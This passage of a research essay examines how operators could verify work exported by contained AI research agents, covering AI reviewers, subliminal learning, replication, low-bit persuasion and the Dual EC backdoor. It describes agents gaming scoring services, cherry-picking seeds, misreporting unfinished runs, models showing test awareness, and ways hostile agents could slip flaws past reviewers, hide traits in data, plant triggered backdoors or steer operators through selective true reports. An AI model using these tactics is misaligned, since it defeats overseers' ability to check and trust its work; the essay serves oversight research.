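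The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About a year and a half later, by February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. If these gains carry over to machine learning, an operator could afford to have several different models review everything the agents produce.

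The 99% figure comes from the benchmark's single-error pool. Recall is lower when a paper contains several errors, and the reviewers' confidence scores are too unreliable for deciding when a person should take over. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measure only errors that fit their classification, which they don't claim is complete. When they describe the benchmark's aims, they discuss unreliable AI-generated research but not an author who designs errors to get past the reviewer. The result is therefore encouraging for catching ordinary mistakes, but it is only weak evidence that the reviewer would catch sabotage.

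Repeated attempts could greatly increase hostile agents' chances of getting a flawed result past a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misses 1% of a type of error, and the agents can run a copy of that reviewer inside the contained environment. They can keep rewriting the result until the copy misses the flaw. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, 100 attempts would give them a 63% chance of success, and 300 attempts about 95%. The operator would need to keep its reviewers secret, or at least use some that the agents can't practise on.

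Performance also varies by subject. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes a study by Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory. Each contained an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The study predates the model with 99% recall and its sample is small, but errors in a theoretical argument may be harder to find than errors in a policy evaluation.

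A review that finds no errors does not certify that a claim is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes this point about its own method, in which one AI agent attacks another's results. If the attacker fails to break a claim, this shows only that its particular attempts failed, and neither agent would notice a flawed assumption that they share. Untrusted researchers and their AI reviewers may well share such assumptions if they come from the same model family.

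### Subliminal learning

An artifact can support its claim perfectly and still be dangerous to use. The best evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which one language model (the student) picks up traits from another (the teacher) by training on its output, even though the output is unrelated to those traits.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect (*Nature*, 2026). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises one of the experiments. The researchers told the teacher to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. After training on these, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although the researchers had removed any output that referred to the trait. Misaligned behaviour also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

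Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could also carry a preference. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and told it to love a certain animal while paraphrasing them faithfully. An AI judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the researchers filtered out words related to the animal. They trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. It favoured the chosen animal more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The increase was 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, but only two to three for wolves and elephants. The change for owls was not statistically significant.

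The dolphin effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins, so a reviewer who read every line would have found nothing in their favour.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In these experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that a sufficiently small training step on any output of such a teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument shows why the content of the output hardly matters.

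Let both models start with parameters θ, and let the teacher then change by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step is

δ = η JᵀJΔ

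where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

which can't be negative, whatever the input. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it has a positive component along that change whenever the two outputs differ. If the student starts from other parameters, its own J no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails.

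Experiments with different starting models have given mixed results. According to Gisler and colleagues, one study found transfer between them, but its data still contained hints of the trait after filtering. An operator might therefore train only unrelated models on the agents' data. This restriction is awkward for an AI company, which may want to use one of its own models as a research agent and train that model's successor on the results.

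The training method matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) with less compute by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended heavily on the instructions that came before each question. In one case, a model named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% when given none. The original model named wolves in 9% of its answers.

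These results make subliminal learning look like an unreliable way to pass on a trait. But they come from small models with downloadable weights, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so they may not explain the experiments on GPT-4.1 nano. They suggest ways to reduce the risk of using a dataset, such as training all the weights or starting from an unrelated model, but they don't show that the dataset itself is safe.

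### Searching for the hidden signal

The operator could try to measure the data's effects instead of reading it. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, whatever the example seems to be about. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested three such methods on three models, using preferences for three animals on each. On one model, the best method worked well for dogs. A student trained only on the lowest-ranked examples mentioned dogs less often than the original model did. It did much worse for elephants, and on another model, ranking whole examples had almost no effect except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

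These methods also require someone to name the behaviour in advance. The researchers knew which animal to look for, but an operator generally won't know which trait to suspect.

Egan and colleagues try to remove this requirement. They fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting changes in its weights. Skills vary from task to task, but a trait the teacher puts into everything should produce nearly the same change each time. They recovered the animal preferences without specifying them in advance. The method always identifies some change in the weights, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to check by exaggerating that change and watching how the model's behaviour shifts.

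The method assumes the trait is present throughout the data. Agents who knew about the method might put the trait into only one dataset. Egan and colleagues argue that an unevenly transferred trait is less worrying because the student won't show it reliably. This is reasonable for accidental bias, but a hostile agent may need its trait to appear only once.

### From proofs to weights

How completely the operator can check an artifact depends on its intended use. A formal proof is the clearest success, because a proof assistant can determine whether the theorem follows and nothing else about the file matters. That changes if the company trains a model on a million correct proofs, because the agents had plenty of freedom in how to write each one. Cloud and colleagues found that traits could pass between models through code and written mathematical reasoning, so checked proofs might carry them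 as well.

Code falls somewhere in between. The power-law cooldown takes only a few lines, all of which a competent reader can understand, so exporting them is not very different from exporting the form. In a training system with tens of thousands of lines, a reader could easily miss a small but harmful detail, as the stray full stop in XZ Utils suggests.

The operator can check that every item in a dataset is accurate and still not know what a model will learn from the whole set. Weights are even harder to check, because they contain no individual statements to verify and the model may behave differently on untested inputs. Suppose the agents trained a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular 64-bit code. A billion tests with random codes would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. The operator can recompute the weights to learn where they came from, but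 if the agents supplied the training data, the recomputed model will contain the same flaw.

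## The case that a successful re-run shows too little

The operator can learn little from a successful replication. The trusted team follows the specification on what to change and what to measure, so if the agents chose a poor test, the team will probably repeat it. Sceptics add that there may be no good test for the claims that matter most for safety.

### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes how a reviewer re-ran every research agent's first draft from start to finish. Every re-run reproduced the reported numbers, and one regenerated paper matched the original byte for byte. The main faults were in how the agents interpreted and presented the numbers. One agent found that an adjustment had no effect, but there had been very little to adjust. Another led its abstract with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions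 that had given different results.

The paper whose re-run matched byte for byte had the worst fault. Its agent reported a gain from adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent items such as texts), but adding scrambled embeddings or changing the random seed had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule for this situation in advance but didn't apply it.

If a trusted team received this claim on a form that asked only for a comparison with and without the embeddings, the team might well see a gain too. It would learn that the content of the embeddings had nothing to do with the gain only if someone thought of scrambling them. Similarly, a successful re-run of the learning-rate claim shows that the new schedule lowers the loss of a one-billion-parameter model, but not that the model is better at anything people use it for.

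### Which claims have a good test

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, success is measured by a single quantity, such as a language model's loss. Experiments in ordinary science take more judgment to interpret, but further experiments can often settle disagreements. In conceptual research, people think, argue and come to a view without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith calls this "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

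Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, includes experiments and arguments. A trusted team can re-run an experiment on whether a training method makes a model more honest, but it can't re-run an argument that a company's safety plan would stop a deceptive model.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part. Some AIs may be scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue power at their operators' expense. Evidence about such an AI's motives may be unreliable, so its operators have to rely more on checking its output. He therefore has more hope of getting safe experimental work from possible schemers than safe conceptual work. He also thinks experiments of roughly the present kind may be enough to build safe AI researchers as good as the top human experts, and these AIs could then help with the rest. If he is right, a filter that handles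 only experiments would still be very useful.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that tasks people can't supervise well occur throughout alignment research, and that human approval doesn't show that such work is correct. Automation could then lead to more systematic errors that nobody notices. Errors can also enter when someone combines many results into an overall judgment, and replicating each result separately wouldn't reveal those errors.

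Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that capability research has an advantage over alignment research because its results are easier to measure. Coding and mathematics problems have known answers, and a model can't fake a high score. The strongest models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Lermen points out that alignment research mostly lacks such measures, because properties like not deceiving people are hard to define and score.

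Even where a test exists, the model may detect it. Lermen cites an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in which the model's internal activity showed signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts, although its output mentioned being tested in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed this internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

A re-run can reproduce a result without revealing that it has been misinterpreted. Suppose contained agents claim that a training method makes models more honest, but the method really teaches them to recognise honesty tests. The trusted team writes its own code, chooses its own random seeds, trains a new model and gets the same excellent score. This can happen even if nobody cheated or made a mistake in the experiment. An operator who relies on re-runs may therefore confirm capability findings reliably but let through safety findings that are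 wrong.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that no output of a very capable AI would be both powerful enough to make the world safe and simple enough for people to check before they used it. The AI would know the subject better than they did, and they couldn't foresee all the consequences of acting on its output.

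Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that checking research is usually much easier than producing it, and saw no reason why alignment research should be an exception.

Recent experience supports Christiano about the work AI agents do today. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that understanding and verifying their agents' ideas takes them far less time than coming up with those ideas would. But they expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but that nobody can understand.

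Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes GRH Polymath, a collaboration trying to extract a readable proof from a computer-checked one that no one yet understands. The computer can confirm that the theorem is true, but the mathematicians still have to work out why.

A re-run can likewise show that something happens without showing why. That is often enough for a learning-rate schedule, because a user who gets the saving doesn't need the explanation. But users of a method meant to keep a much more capable model under control have to predict what will happen in situations they can't safely try first, so they need to know why the method worked in the experiment. Christiano's point therefore applies to many of the findings an operator would want to export, while Yudkowsky's applies to the few most important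 ones.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The study by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, is a good test of how much a re-run can show, because the agents' work had a clear score and they still found ways to game it. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label the training examples. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

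The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. In the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (a − a_weak) / (a_true − a_weak)

Here a is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, a_weak is the weak model's accuracy, and a_true is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If a_weak were 60% and a_true were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that a is 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that a is 79.4%.

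Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and they exploited this and other weaknesses in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. The table shows what would probably happen if a trusted team repeated the agents' methods with its own seeds but the same kind of data and the same score.

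| What the agents did | Result of the re-run |
|---|---|
| Tried many seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one | Most of the gain from luck disappears |
| Changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label | The gain disappears, because the team has no access to the labels |
| Wrote and ran tests on computer programs to label them, ignoring the weak model | The high score returns, but a reader can see this step on the form |
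| Chose the most frequent answer to each mathematics problem | The high score returns |
| Grouped programs by the model that had written them and learned which groups were usually correct | The high score returns |

A re-run deals well with seed-picking, which seems to be common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Once the researcher removed the selection that the rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

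The shortcuts in the last two rows are much harder to catch. Wen and colleagues had prepared out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ from the training data. For mathematics, they trained on one collection of problems and tested on questions from a well-known competition. Methods that relied on shortcuts passed these tests too. Picking the most frequent answer, for example, still works because that answer is often correct on the new problems for the same reason as on the old ones. A trusted team could change the problems and every seed, get an excellent score, and still have a method that learns nothing from the weak model.

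The researchers knew about these shortcuts and used the chatbot task for the main competition because it was harder to exploit. So the 0.97 doesn't come from the shortcuts, but it may still be somewhat too high, because the agents could choose among methods by their scores on the test data.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' best ideas at production scale. The method estimates when the weak model is likely to be wrong and combines its labels with the strong model's predictions. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

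A re-run at the original scale could have passed without revealing this. The failure is hard to interpret, though. Sonnet's own judgments on the new data were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect they asked for them in the wrong way. They had tried only one simple method. The idea may not carry over, or a competent team may have failed to get a good idea to work.

### A later study whose gains carried over

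A second Anthropic study had more success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed training methods for models of two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

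The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting one test. Agents had three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

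For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved on the original model in a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on larger models. The method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times the size of the original, and the largest model tested was 4.7 times the size. The researchers also ran audits in which another AI invented new scenarios to try to provoke the misbehaviour. The best methods did better than the original models in almost all of these audits.

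The benchmarks explain part of the difference from the weak-to-strong result. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. An operator who replicates a claim with one measure may therefore confirm an effect that hardly exists on other measures.

The top score for each problem is the best of about 150 attempts, so it is biased upwards. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a luckier score. Re-running the methods with fresh seeds would correct for both the upward bias and the lucky re-runs.

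A re-run wouldn't reveal side effects that its tests are too small to detect. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with 200 questions about following instructions, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed. A trusted team that used the same rule would probably pass them too.

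In a separate experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. This suggests that automated methods can work on production models, although the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a more cautiously titled version of the study, warns that the results may not extend to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training.

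### What a re-run does catch

Re-running is still useful, because many claims by agents fail at a more basic level. Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check in the study by Lee and colleagues, 90 didn't match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. Some papers had more than one of these problems.

One agent planned to test four types of model at two settings each but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the same incomplete schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent accepted this result.

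A trusted team that re-runs an experiment doesn't have to work out whether the agent's original result was wrong or made up. If the agent reported an effect that doesn't exist, the effect probably won't appear in the re-run. If the agent never ran the experiment but guessed the result correctly, the team will still get a genuine result.

But an agent can describe a real experiment selectively. Another agent in the same study found that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost when the agent used the full dataset. The agent disclosed the method's shortcomings in its paper, but if it had put only the favourable split on a form, an exact replication would have confirmed the claim. Even if every form were complete, agents could still choose which true claims to report.

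*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, tests both the strengths and the limits of re-running on a much larger scale. Maier (2026) describes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

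Many conclusions were wrong even though the results had been recalculated successfully, so a successful recalculation proves little. A guest editor of the agents' own journal turned 276 criticisms by referees into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main finding, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The proportion would presumably be lower for the whole collection, because referees had already questioned the claims the editor tested.

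Replication from a specification would have removed some of the faults. In one submission, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A team writing its own code would probably not repeat either fault. One agent found leaked answers in its own study. Without them, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

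Reading a description was a poor substitute for running anything. Maier reports that referees who saw only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A trusted reader who sees only a form may also have difficulty telling faulty work from corrected work.

Re-running an experiment can also make a false conclusion look better supported. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Suppose an effect is real but so small that an experiment has a 20% chance of detecting it. The original experiment and a re-run of the same size will both miss it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the operator may then count the absence of an effect as confirmed.

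A true finding can also be unimportant. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents did rigorous research but still needed human guidance. According to Maier, AI judges rated the agents' papers about two points higher than human papers for rigour on a ten-point scale, but slightly lower for novelty and significance.

### Changing more than the seeds

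Defenders of replication can answer much of this by changing more of the experiment. New seeds mainly test whether the agents were lucky. New data can expose a shortcut, a different model can show whether the effect depends on one size or design, and a different measure can show whether the method improved the intended quality or only one score. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets for this reason. When they moved two ideas from the chatbot task to mathematics and programming, the best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where it relied on an ability the strong model largely lacked.

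Suppose, as an invented example, that the agents submit 100 claims, of which 40 describe general effects, 30 depend on shortcuts and 30 are luck. Suppose also that 90% of the first two groups and 5% of the lucky results pass a re-run that changes only the seeds. About 65 claims then get through, and only 56% of those describe general effects. Extra tests might catch some of the others.

The team then retests the surviving claims on new data. In this test, 80% of the general effects pass, along with 20% of the shortcuts and 5% of the lucky results. About 34 claims remain, and 84% of them are general. But the trusted side has now rejected 11 of the 40 general effects and has had to do a second set of runs.

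Stating on the form where a claim is supposed to hold can reduce these losses. The agents could give the smallest and largest model sizes at which they expect the new learning-rate schedule to work, instead of a single size. With eight permitted sizes there are 36 such ranges, so the field would carry about 5.2 bits instead of three. The team could then test a size in the range that the agents might not have tried. If the schedule failed there, the team could still accept a narrower claim about the sizes at which it had worked.

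New data help only if they don't contain the same shortcut, as the mathematics test showed. The trusted side should ask people who had no part in the original dataset to build another one in a different way. It should also be careful about telling the contained agents which claims passed. Every verdict gives them information about the trusted side's tests, and with enough verdicts they could optimize for those tests as they did with the scoring service. Limiting submissions may not help much. Wen and colleagues found that a limit prevented the agents' tricks only when it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

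Varying the experiment further doesn't help when there is no valid test of the claim. The team can measure honesty in several ways, but a dishonest model that recognises all of them as tests may still pass every one. For conceptual research, there may be no experiment to vary.

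## How much influence a short specification can carry

The case for exporting only a specification depends on how many different messages the agents are allowed to send. That number limits how many outcomes they can choose among, but not how much each outcome matters. A single bit can determine whether a company adopts a new training method, so an operator has to consider a message's possible effects as well as its length.

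### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much help a strong language model can give a weak one in ten bits. They used two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt, such as whether it applied a tax to the right items. Opus answers each question with one bit, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't count towards the ten bits, because anyone with the same small model and settings can regenerate them. Opus's full answers to the problems averaged 160 to 1,080 tokens (roughly 2,700 to 18,000 bits), depending on the type of problem.

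The researchers looked at problems from eight sets that Haiku had got wrong and a larger model had got right. After ten answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the five easier sets and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones.

This looks alarming for an operator whose forms carry 26 or 160 bits, but Haiku also used more computation on each problem, and questioning its own work can help even if no other model answers. The researchers therefore ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, with no bits from Opus.

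| Problems | Number | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
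| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Most of the gain also appears in the control. Averaged over the eight sets, Opus's answers added about two percentage points, and on algebra and AIME Haiku did slightly better without them. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku recovered two-thirds of those alone. In 31% of all recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so Haiku corrected its solution without Opus pointing out a mistake.

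The study doesn't show that ten bits are harmless, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten bits, which can encode 1,024 values, are enough to specify any of them. Opus had the correct answer when it replied. If the two models had agreed to read the ten bits as a number, Haiku could have got every AIME problem right instead of 7% of them. The protocol achieved less because Haiku had to think of the right questions. When the researchers had Opus write the questions to imitate a better questioner, recovery on the programming problems rose from 38% to 52%, still with only ten answers.

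Rinberg and colleagues conclude that two parties who share a model need to send only the difference between what they mean and what the model would produce anyway. Contained agents and a trusted team share the published literature, common software and perhaps models from the same family. Choosing AdamW takes two bits on the learning-rate form because the team already knows how to build that optimizer. The specification strategy depends on this shared knowledge, because without it a single page could not describe an experiment. But the same knowledge lets a few bits set off a great deal of work. The 26-bit form still leads to at most 67 million different models, and the operator has to consider what the worst of them could do.

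### Thirteen numbers that hold a trained model

A list of settings can even be an artifact in disguise. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuned a language model of about seven billion parameters by training only 13 numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

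U, Σ and V come from W and describe its most important directions. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many parts of the model can share. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers, and its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 76% to 91%. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained model scores 88% in another of the paper's evaluations. But training the 13 numbers also helped with harder problems, raising the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two-thirds of the gain from adjusting all 7.6 billion parameters.

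The 40-field form already carries 160 bits. If a schema had 13 fields for "scaling constants", each with 65,536 permitted values (208 bits in total), the agents could export a fine-tuned model through it. The trusted team would then install that model during the replication. A careful reader might notice, because the form would also have to describe the correction and specify which base model it fits. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, so 208 bits probably can't add a new one. But if the base model is already capable of harm, a change this small could be enough to bring out harmful behaviour. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether it would.

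### Choosing which truths to report

Agents who never lie can still influence people by choosing what to report. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a drug company that decides which animal tests to run first. Suppose the agents have 1,000 findings that would all pass replication, and they may report one. Their choice conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The schema's capacity already includes these bits, because each finding is one of the permitted forms, but the re-run can't remove them, because all the findings pass.

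*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can steer even a perfectly rational receiver. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He must report the investigation's result honestly, but because he can design the investigation as he likes, he can get a conviction 60% of the time.

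The same numbers fit an operator who thinks a new training method has a 30% chance of being safe and will adopt it at 50%. The agents want the operator to adopt it. They propose a test that every safe method passes, along with three in seven of the unsafe ones. Then

P(pass) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The operator adopts the method 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test, and half of these adoptions are mistakes. A trusted team that runs the same test will get the same result. The operator may adopt the method even knowing what the agents want and how weak the test is, because a method that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, which just meets the operator's standard.

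A smaller form wouldn't help, because the agents need only "pass" or "fail". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can always do as well by just recommending an action, so a yes-or-no decision takes one bit. Aybas and Turkel (2019) show in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that limiting the sender to k possible messages makes no difference if the receiver has k or fewer actions to choose from. If the receiver has more, adding one message raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of its current value, so a twelfth message can add no more than 20%.

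A stricter standard of proof helps. If the operator starts with a probability q that the method is safe and adopts it only if that probability rises to at least t, the agents can secure adoption at most a fraction q/t of the time. When q is 30%, raising t from 50% to 80% lowers this limit from 60% to 37.5%, and the share of all cases in which the operator adopts an unsafe method at that limit falls from 30% to 7.5%. But honest tests are noisy too, so under a strict standard the operator will also reject safe methods whose evidence isn't strong enough.

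Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't hide a result, but contained agents can simply leave one out. Frechette (2017) sets their model beside an older one, called disclosure, in which the receiver can verify any claim but the sender may stay silent. Suppose there are 20 honesty tests. A safe method passes all of them, and an unsafe one has a 10% chance of passing each, independently of the others. The agents run all 20 and report one that the method passed. An operator who believes they ran only that test calculates

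P(safe) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%

But an unsafe method has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least one of the 20, so the correct figure is

P(safe) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.88) = 33%

New seeds won't expose this selection if the method really does pass the chosen test. The agents have raised the operator's confidence from 33% to 81% by choosing among 20 tests, a choice that carries 4.3 bits of information. Only an operator who knew about the other 19 tests could treat the agents' silence about them as bad news.

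### Constants that someone else chose

The clearest real case of harm through a specification is in cryptography. Dual_EC_DRBG, usually called Dual EC, is a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random input into a long stream of numbers. Encryption software uses such numbers as secret keys, so nobody should be able to predict them. The US standards agency NIST included Dual EC in a standard in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace how it got there.

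The algorithm uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. At each step, the generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the digits of a coordinate of sQ, and computes its next secret from sP. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

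Someone who knows d can guess the few missing digits of one output, multiply by d to get the next secret, and predict every later output. On the standard's 256-bit curve, Q takes only 257 bits to write down, and nobody else can tell from Q whether anyone knows d.

In October 2004, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence the public key for a random private key. He added that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had "kyboshed" the idea of generating it in a more neutral way. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013, The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had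 engineered the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC. A developer who wrote new code from the standard on trusted machines would still have reproduced the back door, because it was in the constants the standard specified.

Some standards try to prevent this by deriving their constants from a published seed with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can choose the output directly. According to a 2010 industry standard quoted by SafeCurves, this left no room for trapdoors. But Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed in *How to manipulate curve standards* that a designer can keep trying seeds until one produces a suitable output. As a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, they required one constant of a curve to begin with the characters BADA55EC, which happens about once in 4.3 billion tries. They found such a curve within seven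 hours on 41 graphics cards.

Other standards start from a familiar mathematical constant such as e. There is no seed to search, but the designer still chooses the constant, the hash function, the number of digits and the position of a counter. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues tried about a million natural-sounding procedures in a few hours, looking for the shorter string BADA55 anywhere in the resulting constant. Each procedure had about a one in 130,000 chance of producing it, and quite a few did. The number of separate decisions mattered more than the number of options in each, because the options multiply. In the researchers' experience, people who saw one finished procedure noticed only a few of these decisions and couldn't believe there were a million alternatives.

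*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the general rule. If a fraction ε of the acceptable choices has a hidden flaw, and a designer can pick from N of them, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε

where the approximation holds as long as Nε is small. For a form with a capacity of C bits, N is 2^C, so each extra bit doubles the agents' chances. If one form in a billion were flawed, agents with a 26-bit form would have about a 6.5% chance of finding a flawed one. With 160 bits they would be practically certain to have one available. Small forms therefore protect well against rare flaws. They don't protect against common ones, since two bits are enough to pick out a harmful setting if it is one of four on the list.

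A saboteur can do much less by choosing a learning-rate schedule than by choosing an elliptic curve. Changing an exponent in the schedule slightly gives nearly the same model. On a curve, someone may know a secret about one point but not about another that looks just as arbitrary. A saboteur who controls the random choices in a training run can exploit those too.

### Limits the operator can set

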